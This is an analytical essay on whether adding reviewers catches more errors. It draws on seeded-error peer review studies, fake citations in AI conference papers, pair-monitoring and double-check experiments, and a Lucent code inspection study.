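The effect on errors is smaller. Suppose that each person who reads the document finds 30% of its errors, and that misses are independent. One person with an 85% chance of reading it would find about 26% of the errors on average, while five people with a 31% chance each would together find 39%. If each of the five were as likely to read it as a lone reviewer, they would find 77%. Shared responsibility would therefore remove most of the benefit of adding four reviewers.

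People may also try harder when they know that one volunteer won't be enough. According to Kopányi-Peuker, Murnighan and colleagues (1993) asked students about imagined situations and found that more of them said they would volunteer when the group needed more volunteers. The students had no money at stake, and saying one would volunteer is easier than reading a long report, so the finding is only weak evidence that reviewers would try harder.

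If everyone reads the document, the remaining worry is loafing. Five reviewers would do no better than one only if each person's detection rate fell from 30% to about 7%, and loafing experiments rarely show a drop that large. In one such experiment, people shouted less when they thought five others were shouting too. If detection fell by the same proportion, each of six reviewers would find about 22% of errors instead of 30%, and the team would find 78% instead of 88%.

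Reduced effort does more harm when reviewers tend to miss the same errors. An extra reviewer then catches few additional errors, so even a slight drop in effort could cancel that gain.

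## The view that reviewers miss the same errors

Reviewers can all work hard and still miss the same error, perhaps because none of them thinks to look for that kind of mistake or has the time or skill to find it. Ten machine-learning researchers might argue at length about a paper's experiments without any of them adding up the percentages in a table, and an eleventh with the same habits probably wouldn't add them up either.

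The formula for independent reviewers doesn't account for the possibility that reviewers tend to miss the same errors. This can happen even if none of them is lazy, so making people feel more responsible may not help much.

The best evidence comes from medical journals, where researchers have sent papers with seeded errors to large numbers of reviewers.

### Seeded errors in medical papers

For *Who reviews the reviewers?* (1998), Baxt and colleagues wrote a fictitious paper about a migraine treatment, with ten major errors and 13 minor ones, and sent it to the reviewers of an emergency medicine journal. The 203 reviewers who replied found, on average, about a third of the major errors. About two thirds of these reviewers didn't notice that the results didn't support the conclusions.

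Godlee, Gale and Martyn report in the Peer Review Congress' *1997 Abstracts* (1997) that they took a paper a medical journal had accepted, added eight weaknesses with the authors' permission, and sent it to 420 people from the journal's list of reviewers. Of these, 221 replied. The typical respondent commented on two of the eight weaknesses, and nobody commented on more than five.

They also asked some reviewers to sign their reports and others to leave them unsigned, and one group didn't know it was in a study. None of this made a significant difference to the number of weaknesses reviewers found. This is weak evidence against the idea that reviewers miss errors because they don't feel responsible. But the editors presumably knew who had written each report, so even the unsigned reviewers weren't anonymous to them.

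The largest of these experiments took place at the *BMJ*, a British medical journal. For *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004), Schroter, Black and colleagues took three published reports of randomised trials, which assign participants to groups by chance. They removed the authors' names and added nine major and five minor errors to each. Reviewers received the papers one at a time, several months apart.

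*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), a later analysis, covers 607 reviewers. On average, they found 2.58 (29%) of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 (30%) in the second and 3.0 (33%) in the third. The slight rise may be due to dropout rather than practice. Reviewers who dropped out after the first paper had found fewer errors in it than those who stayed (2.11 against 2.67), so the later averages come from a somewhat stronger group.

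The papers were on topics outside the reviewers' specialities, and the reviewers knew they were taking part in a study. Schroter and colleagues thought knowing this could have made them try less hard, because the task was artificial, or harder, because someone was watching. Some reviewers looked up the papers and found the published originals. A few of these reviewers assumed the papers must be good, and others realised that somebody had tampered with them and searched more carefully.

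### Which errors reviewers found

In all three papers, the error reviewers found most often was biased randomisation, which means that participants weren't assigned to groups truly by chance. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection spotted it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who didn't. Reviewers were particularly likely to miss errors about the study's context.

This is roughly what one would expect if reviewers look for what their training has taught them to look for. Anyone trained to assess medical trials knows to check the randomisation, but far fewer people habitually check whether a table agrees with the text or whether the bars on a chart match their labels.

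It isn't clear whether reviewers rejected the paper because they found errors such as biased randomisation, or disliked it from the start and then searched for reasons to reject it.

Schroter and colleagues also tested whether training helps. After the first paper, one group of reviewers attended a full-day workshop on what editors want and how to assess a randomised trial. A second group got a package of similar material to study at home, and a third got nothing. On the second paper, the home-study group found an average of 3.14 major errors, the workshop group 2.96 and the untrained group 2.13. About six months later, on the third paper, the same groups averaged 3.37, 3.18 and 2.71, and the differences were no longer statistically significant after adjusting for how well each reviewer had done at the start.

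A day of training helped people find about one more error out of nine, and the advantage then shrank. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, a review of the research up to 2022, reports with low confidence that trained reviewers found an average of 3.25 errors and untrained reviewers 2.7. Those figures come from a single study with 418 reviewers and nine errors, which appears to be the same *BMJ* trial, so they don't count as a second confirmation.

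The *BMJ* course helped only a little, but in *Less is More*, developers did far better when told to look for security problems. That instruction applied to the code they were reviewing, while the course covered trials in general and came months before some of the reviews. A reminder may work better than a course when reviewers have the skill to find an error but don't think to look for it.

### How unequal errors affect a team

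An average of 2.58 errors detected out of nine could arise in several ways, with different consequences for a team. The following example illustrates this with detection rates chosen to fit the average, because the *BMJ* trial did not measure them.

Suppose each reviewer has a 60% chance of finding each of three easy errors and a 13% chance of finding each of six hard ones. On average, a reviewer finds 3 × 0.6 + 6 × 0.13 = 2.58 errors. If all nine errors were equally easy to find, a reviewer with the same average would have a 29% chance of finding each one.

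Three reviewers would find each easy error with probability 1 − 0.4³, or 94%, and each hard one with probability 1 − 0.87³, or 34%. Together they would find 3 × 0.94 + 6 × 0.34 errors, or about 4.9. With equally easy errors, they would find about 5.7. The same calculation for other team sizes gives:

| Reviewers | Errors found, three easy and six hard | Errors found, all equally easy |
|---|---|---|
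| 1 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 5 | 6.0 | 7.3 |
| 10 | 7.5 | 8.7 |

In this example, each reviewer's chance of finding a particular error doesn't depend on what the others find. Their misses still overlap, because the hard errors are hard for everyone. A reviewer misses 71% of the nine errors on average. But if one reviewer has missed an error, it is more likely to be a hard one, so a second reviewer has a 78% chance of missing it too.

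The overlap makes extra reviewers less useful, but five reviewers still find more than twice as many errors as one. Adding reviewers would help very little only if some errors were nearly impossible for anyone on the team to find. For example, if every reviewer had an 86% chance of finding each of three easy errors and no chance of finding the hard ones, each would still find 2.58 errors on average, but even a hundred reviewers would never find more than three. That is too extreme for the *BMJ* trial, where many reviewers missed even the easiest error, but it may be realistic for a launch team in which nobody knows how a particular test was run.

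The example also suggests whom to add. After three reviewers, about four errors remain, nearly all of them hard. A fourth reviewer like the others would find about 0.6 of these on average. One with the opposite strengths, who has a 60% chance of finding each hard error and a 13% chance of finding each easy one, would find about 2.4. On a full set of errors with equally many hard and easy ones, this reviewer would do no better than any of the others, but they add four times as much here because they are good at finding the errors the others tend to miss.

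### Errors that reviewers saw but didn't report

Experiments of this kind count the errors that reviewers write down, but reviewers may notice others. Richard Smith, a former editor of the *BMJ*, argued that peer review doesn't work, citing an experiment in which no reviewer spotted more than five of eight errors. Trisha Greenhalgh, an Oxford professor who was one of the reviewers, replied in a letter to *Times Higher Education*.

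Greenhalgh didn't know the paper was part of an experiment. She told the editors it had fatal flaws and would probably never be publishable, listed three of them, and offered to look more closely if they wanted a fuller list, but they never asked for one. An experimenter who counted her comments would conclude she had missed at least five of the eight errors, though she may have noticed some of those or could have found them if she had kept going. She suspected that many other reviewers had done the same.

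Schroter and colleagues acknowledged that some of their reviewers might also have stopped once they had found enough errors in a paper to reject it. An average close to three errors is what we would expect if many reviewers stopped after listing three fatal flaws.

However, reviewers who did not recommend rejection had less reason to stop early. A reviewer who wants a paper revised should list everything that needs fixing, but these reviewers reported fewer errors than those who rejected it. Similarly, in the study by Baxt and colleagues, reviewers who wanted to accept the fictitious paper identified about 17% of its major errors, while those who wanted to reject it identified about 39%. Greenhalgh's objection therefore explains some of the low detection rates, but probably not the lowest ones.

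After fixing the three flaws in a launch presentation, its author can send it round again, which gives reviewers another chance to find the rest. If the author publishes it instead, the other errors reach the public whether or not the reviewer had seen them. Adding reviewers won't help much if they all stop after listing the same three glaring flaws.

### Readers told to look for contradictions

In *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report* (2015), Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues asked 260 people to examine the tables and figures of a published heart study for discrepancies, meaning statements or results that can't both be true. Participants didn't have to decide whether the study should be published. The researchers planted no errors; the article had been published with 39 discrepancies, including two that the researchers hadn't noticed until participants pointed them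 out.

Several of the errors were obvious once pointed out. The article gave a figure of 18.1% for a group of 200 patients, which is impossible because each patient is 0.5% of the group. It also reported a fall from 1546 to 1539 as a change of −29.3, when it is −7.

Readers missed 95.3% of the discrepancies on average, and 62% found none. Half the readers were medical students, and those who recorded their time typically spent about 20 minutes, so they were a poor substitute for experienced reviewers. But the typical reader who wasn't a student also found none.

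Some discrepancies were much easier to find than others. About 18% of the 260 readers noticed the easiest one, but none noticed that the article's figures implied a patient with a score of −24.8 on a scale that has no negative values. If all 39 discrepancies had been equally easy to find and readers had missed them independently, the chance that all 260 would miss a given one would have been about four in a million.

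Many readers also said afterwards that they had been thinking about the article's conclusions or comparing the two groups of patients, although they were told to look for discrepancies. Only 30% described looking for discrepancies in both of the first two tables. This is good evidence that people can miss errors because they are looking for something else, even when they have just been told what to look for.

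A smaller team of experts did much better, but they also missed some of the same errors. In *Frequency of discrepancies in retracted clinical trial reports versus unretracted reports*, three scientists each read 100 trial reports separately. Of the discrepancies they found, 299 were found by only one scientist, 78 by two, and 69 by all three. A senior scientist then found another 33 that all three had missed.

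These figures let us test whether the scientists found discrepancies independently. If they did, and each had the same chance p of finding every discrepancy, the number that exactly two found, divided by the number that exactly one found, should be about p/(1 − p). Here it is 78/299, or 0.26, so p would be about 21%. All three scientists should then have found only about seven discrepancies in common, but they found 69. The mismatch remains even if one scientist was better than the others. Some discrepancies must have been much easier to find than others, or all three scientists must have read some reports more carefully.

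Still, the same figures support using more than one reader. The three scientists found an average of about 221 discrepancies each and 446 together, so the second and third readers doubled the total despite the overlap.

### Positive results

Reviewers can also share a bias about when to search for errors. Emerson and colleagues (2010) sent each of 210 reviewers at two bone and joint surgery journals one of two versions of a report on a randomised trial. The versions differed only in whether they reported a positive finding or no difference between the treatments. According to *Positive-outcome bias in peer review*, a summary from the European Association of Science Editors, reviewers found fewer errors in the positive version and were more likely to recommend it for publication.

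One explanation, which Greenhalgh also gives, is that a reviewer who wants to reject a paper has to give reasons, while one who likes it can let small problems pass. But reviewers also scored the methods section higher in the positive version, although it was identical in both. This suggests the result changed how good the study seemed to them, not only how many complaints they wrote.

This is a particular problem for showcase papers, which nearly always report a positive result. The reviewers often work for the laboratory, and may want the result to be true more than an outside reviewer would. Several of them will probably re-run a test that gives an unexpectedly low score, but they may accept an unexpectedly high one without checking it. If a high score makes all of them a little less suspicious, their misses will overlap, and adding another hopeful colleague won't correct the bias.

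Emerson's reviewers were surgeons assessing a medical trial, so the size of the effect in AI laboratories is unknown. The effect also can't explain every mistake at a launch, because the wrong number on OpenAI's deception slide reached the livestream even though it made GPT-5 look worse than o3.

### Fake citations at AI conferences

A more recent example comes from papers at AI conferences. People who use language models to write references sometimes cite papers that don't exist. Several reviewers see each submission, and any of them could confirm the error by searching for the cited title.

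*Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) searched for such references in papers accepted by the leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) and by USENIX Security. The paper's program, RefChecker, looks up every reference in several publication databases, then searches the web for those it can't find.

They counted a reference as fake only if the cited work did not exist or its list of authors was substantially wrong. They ignored wrong years and venues, small variations in names, and references to a draft that had since been published. These are ordinary mistakes that people made long before language models.

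Usually, fewer than 1% of references were fake, but a paper has many references. In 2025, about one in twenty papers at NeurIPS and at USENIX Security contained at least two references that were likely fake. Some papers had five or more, and some award-winning papers also had likely fakes.

GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text and fake citations, got a much lower count. Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, in *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, scanned 4,841 papers and listed 100 fake citations in 53 of them, or about 1.1%. A rate of one in twenty would mean about 265 of the roughly 5,300 accepted papers, and that rate includes only papers with at least two fake citations.

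The definitions don't seem to explain the gap, since GPTZero also counted real papers with the wrong authors, including one citation that left out two authors and added another. A more likely explanation is that GPTZero published only citations that a staff member had confirmed by hand. It said it had found hundreds and described its list as "at least" 100, so 53 papers is a minimum. RefChecker's figure is an estimate based on likely fakes, some of which may be real works that are hard to find.

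Checking by hand can greatly reduce a count of fake references. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education research, began with 464 suspicious references and confirmed only 30 as fake, in 14 papers. The researchers were deliberately cautious, so some of the other 434 may also have been fake. The share of NeurIPS papers with a fake citation is therefore hard to estimate, but it is probably well above GPTZero's 1.1%.

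Audits of other collections also give figures of 1% to 2%, though they cover different years. *GhostCite* (2026) reports invalid or fabricated citations in 1.07% of 56,381 AI and security papers from 2020 to 2025, which includes years before ChatGPT existed. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) found them in almost 300 of more than 17,000 papers from three language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025. Half of those 300 papers came from the most recent conference, so a two-year average understates the current problem. The problem also extends beyond AI research. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined four large collections of scientific papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 fake citations appeared in them in 2025.

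### Whose task it was to check the references

Each of the 53 NeurIPS papers on GPTZero's list had three to five expert reviewers, according to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026). Reviewers could have spotted some of the fake references without searching for them. One reference listed its authors as "John Doe and Jane Smith", and another as "Firstname Lastname and Others". One paper had at least 13 fake references, several with unfinished identification numbers.

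It is hard to believe that several people read that paper's reference list carefully and none noticed anything. More likely, nobody read it, or somebody noticed and said nothing. But GPTZero's list can't be used to calculate a detection rate, because it leaves out any papers that reviewers rejected for fake references.

Goldman (2026) reports in *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers* that the NeurIPS board told Fortune it had instructed reviewers in 2025 to flag hallucinations. Reviewers could follow that instruction by mentioning any fake reference they happened to see, without looking up every reference or even opening the list.

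Looking up every reference would also take a lot of time. If each paper had 50 references, each reference took a minute to check, and four reviewers checked them all, the 21,575 papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2025 would take about 72,000 hours, three quarters of it spent repeating another reviewer's work. Russinovich and colleagues' program cost about $0.04 per paper in one large scan. At that rate, checking all the NeurIPS papers would cost under $900. *CiteAnchor* (2026) reports that ICLR and NeurIPS both used automatic checks for their 2026 conferences and passed suspicious references to human reviewers.

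The authors could have checked the citations more easily than anyone, since they were supposed to have read the works they cited. But in a survey of 94 researchers described in *GhostCite*, 41.5% said they copy formatted references without checking them. When asked what they do about a suspicious reference, 44.4% chose an answer that amounted to doing nothing. Some fake citations may therefore have got through after a reviewer noticed them, as with the flaws that Greenhalgh didn't list.

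This makes it hard to tell which view the fake citations support. If no reviewer thinks of references as something to check, they all miss the same errors for the same reason, and adding a sixth reviewer won't help. If each reviewer assumes that the authors or another reviewer has checked, the cause is shared responsibility. The published counts fit both explanations. A conference could test them by asking one named reviewer to check the references on some papers, giving all reviewers the general instruction on the rest, and comparing the results.

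Skipping the references can be sensible for an individual reviewer. The NeurIPS board pointed out that an incorrect reference doesn't necessarily invalidate a paper's content, and that an author may only have asked a language model to format a partly remembered citation. A reviewer with three hours to spend may do more good by examining the experiments. But if all four reviewers do this, they duplicate each other's work on the experiments and nobody checks the references.

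## Whether two people checking find more than one

In much of the research on shared responsibility, people pulled ropes, shouted or reported emergencies. Psychologists have also had people check a machine's or another person's work for mistakes, alone or with a partner, which is much closer to a reviewer's job. These experiments show whether people try less hard with a partner and whether that matters, since two slightly careless reviewers may still find more errors than one careful reviewer.

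### How much effort a pair can afford to lose

Call a lone reviewer's detection rate p, and the detection rate of each member of a pair r. By the formula for independent reviewers, the pair finds 1 − (1 − r)² of the errors. The pair only matches the lone reviewer when this equals p:

1 − (1 − r)² = p

Solving for r gives the break-even point:

r = 1 − √(1 − p)

| A lone reviewer finds | The pair breaks even if each member finds | Relative drop |
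|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 49% |
| 30% | 16% | 46% |
| 50% | 29% | 41% |
| 70% | 45% | 35% |
| 90% | 68% | 24% |
| 99% | 90% | 9% |

When errors are hard to find, two reviewers rarely find the same one, so almost everything the second reviewer finds is new. Each reviewer's detection rate can then fall by nearly half before the pair finds fewer errors than one person working alone. When errors are easy to find, the second reviewer mostly finds what the first found. If a lone reviewer finds 90% of errors, an equally careful colleague can add only nine percentage points, and a modest loss of effort by both cancels that gain.

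An easy error here is one that a lone reviewer usually finds, which is different from one that looks obvious once somebody points it out. Nearly all readers of the heart study missed its impossible figures, so a pair would have to lose almost half its effort to find such errors no more often than one person. A pair that does no better than one person on easy errors still catches 90% of them.

The break-even point is lower when reviewers miss the same errors. If half of the errors were impossible for anyone to find, and a lone reviewer found 60% of the rest, that reviewer would still find 30% overall. But a 39% drop in each reviewer's detection rate would then be enough to cancel the benefit of adding a second reviewer, instead of 46%.

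### Watching an automated chemical plant

Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, had 36 people, nearly all of them students, run a simulated control room for about 48 minutes. Participants ordered chemicals, exchanged coolant, and monitored an automated system that diagnosed the state of reaction chambers and proposed what to do. To check a diagnosis fully, they had to click on two readings and compare them with the system's report. If they did nothing for five seconds, the chamber disappeared and another soon followed.

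Some participants did all of this alone. Others met a partner, who sat behind a partition and supposedly shared the monitoring task. The researchers told these participants that both partners were responsible for the task and that only the team's performance would count. The participants couldn't see which diagnoses their partner had checked.

People working alone fully checked an average of 112 of the 144 diagnoses. People with a partner each checked 85, or 25% fewer. Between them, the two partners checked an average of 125 different diagnoses, but the difference from the 112 checked by one person alone was not statistically significant.

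Cymek and colleagues concluded that loafing can cancel the benefit of a second person, which is a little stronger than their numbers support. A lone participant checked 78% of the diagnoses. At that rate, a pair loses its advantage only if each member checks 32% fewer than a lone participant, so a 25% drop should leave the pair slightly ahead, as it did. There were presumably only nine pairs, too few to rule out a real gain of that size. Still, if both members had worked as hard as people did alone, and had chosen independently what to check, they would have covered about 137 diagnoses. Loafing seems to have removed about half of the possible improvement.

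People working alone became slightly more thorough over the 48-minute session, while people with a partner became slightly less thorough. Pairs were clearly ahead in the first eight minutes but then lost almost all of their lead. The loss might be larger in a review that takes several days, but this session was too short to test that.

People with a partner did not report feeling less motivated or less liable for the result, just as Darley and Latané's students denied that other listeners had affected them. The automated system never made a mistake, so the experiment measured how often people checked, not how many errors they found. It also meant that participants who stopped checking never learned that they could miss an error by doing so.

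### What individual feedback changed

Cymek tested detection itself in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), which reports two experiments with a similar combination of tasks, but this time the automation did fail. Participants who shared the monitoring and expected only their team to be evaluated found 25% fewer failures than participants working alone. Even when Cymek combined both partners' results, the pair did no better than one person.

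Other participants also had a partner but expected feedback on their own performance after the session. They checked about as often and found about as many failures as people working alone. The pairs now did better than one person. An earlier Berlin experiment, *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, also found that expecting individual feedback reduced the loss of effort.

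This comparison is the best evidence that two people sharing a checking task can find no more errors than one, and that the cause is motivation. The partner and the task were the same with and without feedback, so the reviewers' similar training or habits can't explain the difference.

But if two people miss errors independently, the same 25% loss would cancel the gain from pairing them only if a lone person finds about 89% of the errors or more. That is plausible for a monitoring task in which anyone who clicks on the right readings can see the failure. The reviewers in the *BMJ* trial found only about 30% of the major errors. If each member of a pair found 25% fewer than that, the pair would still find about 40%, compared with 51% if neither reduced their effort.

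Cymek and colleagues describe a calculation by Scott Sagan, who studies the safety of nuclear facilities. If each new person lowers everyone's reliability by about 15%, a crew of two or three is more reliable than one person, but larger crews eventually become less reliable. For example, if one operator working alone catches 90% of failures and each extra person lowers everyone's rate by 15 percentage points, two or three operators together catch 94%, four catch 91% and five catch 83%.

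Sagan's calculation assumes that effort keeps falling at the same rate as people join. In the rope-pulling and shouting experiments, most of the loss came with the first one or two partners. If checking follows the same pattern, the second reviewer is the most likely to be wasted, and a third or fourth may help more than Sagan calculated.

### Checking one after another

The Berlin pairs worked at the same time, but colleagues often review a document in turn, and the later reader may see what the earlier one marked. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) summarises a study of this arrangement, Cymek and Manzey's "Sequential human redundancy" (2022). Participants inspected the quality of chemicals while doing two other tasks. In one experiment, the second inspector couldn't see the first's ratings, and neither loafed.

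In the other experiment, the second inspector could see the ratings of a very reliable first inspector. Second inspectors checked much less and found fewer defects than people working alone, and they didn't put the effort they saved into their other work. First inspectors, who knew that someone would see their ratings, did not check less. Even so, pairs in both experiments found more defects than one person.

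In the 2024 paper, Cymek removed the other tasks. Sixty participants searched 320 blurred images, designed to resemble mammograms, for the letter E without marking the letter F. The images contained 36 targets. Participants could sharpen only a small part of an image at a time, so the researchers could see where they had looked and for how long. A coloured frame warned participants when they were taking too long.

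When partners couldn't see each other's marks, people in pairs spent as long on each image as people working alone. A lone inspector found 40% of the targets and a pair found 71%. Two independent inspectors who each found 40% would together find about 64%. The pairs did better because their first and second inspectors happened to find more than people working alone, at 50% and 46%. If two inspectors with those rates missed targets independently, they would together find 73%, which is close to the actual result. The pairs also raised more false alarms, but only 3.0 in 320 images compared with 1.6 for a lone inspector.

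The break-even table makes this result less surprising. If an inspector working alone detects 40% of errors, each member of a pair would have to detect 44% fewer before the pair did no better than one inspector alone.

Cymek then repeated the search, this time showing second inspectors marks that appeared to come from the first inspector but were made by a script. The script marked every target correctly for the first three quarters of the session and none after that, to imitate a good colleague who gets tired. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors and 7.6 for people working alone. In the last quarter, without marks, second inspectors found an average of 3.05 of the nine targets. People working alone found 3.21, so this is not clear evidence that the second inspectors loafed.

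Second inspectors raised far fewer false alarms than first inspectors, 0.4 compared with 3.8. Perhaps they thought their job was to confirm marks, not to add any. Cymek calculates that pairs in this experiment found 67% of the last nine targets, but this figure combines the second inspectors' finds with those of first inspectors whose marks they never saw. A real second inspector might have reacted differently to a colleague who was missing more than half of the targets all along.

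In an older experiment that is closer to reviewing a report, *Redundant systems influences on performance*, Conte and Jacobs (1997) had people check documents for errors. According to Cymek, people spent less time on a document and missed more errors when a highly reliable person had already checked it, but not when the earlier checker was less reliable.

In *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)*, Bertović (2016) reports a result that seems to conflict with this. Inspectors looked for cracks and other flaws in images of a copper component. Those who went first and knew that somebody would repeat their work tried as hard as people working alone. Those who went second and were told that their predecessor was very experienced didn't slacken, and even did somewhat better. But that predecessor had found only 66% of the flaws, as Cymek points out, so the second inspectors could see that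 many remained.

Together, these experiments suggest that people ease off more when they see evidence that a partner leaves them little to do than when they merely know they have a partner. In a laboratory with one excellent reviewer, everyone who reads a draft after that reviewer will find few errors and may reasonably learn to skim. They could then miss the errors that the reviewer overlooks when tired.

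### Two-person crews and automation bias

People can trust a machine much as they would trust a reliable colleague, and accept its output instead of checking it. This tendency is called automation bias. In *Automation bias and errors*, Skitka and colleagues (2000) tested whether a second person protects against it.

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes the experiment in detail. Of the 144 students who took part, 48 worked alone and 96 worked in two-person crews. They flew a simple simulated aircraft, keeping it on target while watching a map and four gauges. A computer aid told them when to press a button. The students knew that the aid sometimes made mistakes and that the map and gauges never did.

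The aid failed to announce six events, and on six other occasions it gave an instruction that the map or gauges contradicted. On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Crews did no better than people working alone on either measure.

Participants missed about 31% of the six unannounced events. If two crew members had missed events independently at that rate, and each had spoken up whenever they noticed one, a crew would have missed only about 0.6 of the six on average. With 48 crews and 48 people working alone, the experiment would very probably have detected an improvement that large.

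It is harder to say why the second person didn't help. Only the pilot could press the buttons, and the co-pilot had to watch the instruments and solve 75 multiplication problems. A busy co-pilot may have looked at the instruments only occasionally, or noticed an event and assumed that the pilot had seen it too. Skitka didn't measure how often each person looked, so there is no direct evidence of loafing.

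Both crew members may also have relied on the same aid. In another experiment in the report, students without an aid missed an average of only 0.18 of six such events, while students with an aid missed 2.44. The events were easy to notice for anyone watching for them. Two people who both wait for the same computer to announce events will miss the same ones, even if neither is lazy.

Skitka and colleagues also varied the instructions. Participants told that they could verify the aid's instructions followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong ones, and those told that they must verify them followed 3.31. A third group, who learned about automation bias, the two kinds of error it causes and how to prevent them, followed 2.59, significantly fewer than either other group. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction on the screen made no difference, and no training reduced how many unannounced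 events participants missed. Explaining the bias to people seems to work better than ordering them to check, though the group that received the explanation still followed more than two fifths of the wrong instructions.

### Double checks in real workplaces

Most of these experiments used students, who had practised for a few minutes, worked with a stranger and had nothing to lose. The results could overstate loafing, since people tend to try harder when the task matters to them. They could also understate it, because Cymek suggests that workers may feel less closely observed than participants in a laboratory, and so loaf more.

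In *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks*, McMullan, Urwin and colleagues (2023) looked for evidence from high-risk industries outside healthcare. Although these industries have used double checks for decades, the researchers found only nine studies: two on aviation, three on chemical manufacturing tasks, and four psychology experiments on proofreading and visual search. They conclude that none of the nine showed that two people detect errors better than one.

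That verdict is too pessimistic given what is now known. Pairs did better in both 2022 experiments and both 2024 experiments, and in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* they did better when they expected individual feedback. A small study that finds no significant difference, like the one with 125 checks against 112, also doesn't prove that the second person added nothing. But the review does show how little evidence there was for a rule that many industries treat as obvious.

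Hospitals have more data, because nurses often have to double-check medicines before giving them. In 2016, observers at a children's hospital in Sydney watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses. Hospital policy required an independent double check for 3,563 of these, which meant neither nurse should tell the other what to expect. Only 36 doses (1%) got one. For 3,296 doses (92.5%), one nurse told the other some of the information the other was supposed to check, such as the name of the drug. The remaining 231 had an incomplete check or none.

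Nurses made errors in 72 of every 100 double-checked doses and 71 of every 100 doses that weren't double-checked. Any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy counted as an error, except bad timing, so many of the errors were presumably minor. After adjustment for differences between nurses, patients and circumstances, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a double check, but the true effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 35% lower to 21% higher.

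The second nurse spent an average of 6.4 minutes on each check. Across the hospital, that took about 133 hours of nurses' time a day and cost roughly 2.7 million Australian dollars a year, with little measurable benefit. The nurses hardly ever checked independently, though, so the result doesn't show that independent double checks are ineffective. A check isn't independent if the checker first hears "this is 5 mg of morphine, isn't it?", because they are then likely to see 5 mg of morphine.

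Double-checking looked better where it was voluntary. Nurses asked for a second check on 416 of the 1,577 doses that didn't require one, and the error rate was 29 per 100 for these and 37 per 100 for the rest. Nurses who ask for help may have a particular doubt, so their colleague knows where to look, or they may just be more careful. The observers couldn't separate these explanations because the checks weren't assigned at random.

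Other hospital studies offer weak evidence that double-checking helps. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a comparison in which nurses made 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with double-checking and 2.98 with single-checking. The rate was 29% lower with double-checking, but it took about 1,160 double checks to prevent one error, and the researchers who ran the comparison doubted that the difference mattered clinically. The error rate they found is also hundreds of times lower than the one in Sydney, so they must have used a much narrower definition of error or missed most of the errors.

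*A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) avoided that problem by using planted errors. The researchers randomly assigned 43 pairs of nurses to double-check or single-check medicines for a simulated patient. Seven of the 21 double-checking pairs noticed a dose that was wrong for the patient's weight, compared with two of the 22 single-checking pairs. With so few pairs, that difference could be due to chance. Double-checking had a clearer advantage in detecting a vial that contained the wrong drug. Four of the single-checking pairs double-checked anyway, which probably reduced the measured difference between the groups.

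The review *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* found 13 hospital studies. According to a summary by NursingCenter (2019), only seven tested whether double-checking was associated with fewer errors, and five relied at least partly on staff to report mistakes, which misses many. Of the three studies the reviewers considered good, two found fewer errors with double-checking and the third only measured how often nurses did it.

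The results are mixed partly because hospitals use the word "check" for very different activities. Pfeiffer (2020) defines a check as a comparison of information from two or more sources, for example a prescription and the label on an infusion bag. By that definition, a second person who rereads a launch slide without opening the test results hasn't checked its numbers, however carefully they read. A signature on a record doesn't show whether anyone made such a comparison. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a review of what helps and hinders nurses, also warns that a recorded double check may not have been independent.

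In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task* (McMullan, Aryal and colleagues, 2025), 198 people worked in pairs for 32 minutes to identify trains on the wrong route. Pairs who checked independently were more accurate than pairs who checked together. No one worked alone, so we can't tell whether the collaborating pairs did any better than one person would have. Participants were also more accurate when they only had to match two pieces of information than when they had to analyse the situation. Comparing a bar with its label is a matching task, so two people checking independently would probably have caught the error in the GPT-5 chart, provided both knew it was part of their job.

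## What code review records show

At many software companies, anyone who wants to change a program submits the change through a website, and at least one colleague must approve it before it becomes part of the product. The website records whom the programmer asked to review it, who replied, and how long it took. If the program later breaks, someone can often trace the fault to one change and see who approved it.

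Code review records can help show how many people review a change and whether a particular person is responsible for reviewing it. People often confuse the two. For example, a review request sent to a group of forty people may end with only one of them reading the change.

Code review records, like lists of published errors, usually show only the bugs that reviewers missed, so researchers can rarely calculate a detection rate. When a change never causes trouble, the reviewer may have caught its bugs, or the author may not have made any.

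### Team size at Lucent

The best evidence on the number of reviewers is old and comes from an experiment rather than ordinary records. *Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997) analysed 88 code inspections at Lucent Technologies, a telephone equipment maker. Six programmers were writing a compiler, a program that translates code from one language to another. They and five colleagues did nearly all the inspecting over 18 months.

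For each inspection, a researcher drew the team size and members at random. Teams had one, two or four people, and sometimes two separate teams inspected the same code. As in Fagan's method, everyone searched for defects alone before the team met, but they had no checklist. The researcher attended 125 of the 130 meetings to make sure people reported accurately what they had found and when.

Larger teams did not find significantly more defects. If team size had no effect, chance alone would produce differences at least this large about 61% of the time, or 51% for a second team. Team size accounted for less than 1% of the variation in the number of defects found, while whether two particular people were present accounted for about 18%.

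However, the researchers stopped using single inspections by one person partway through the experiment because these had found the fewest defects. Only seven had taken place, and one of the two influential people did none of them, so the low defect count may partly reflect who was inspecting. Still, the experiment doesn't prove that one reviewer is as good as several, though it gives some reason to think that four are not much better than two.

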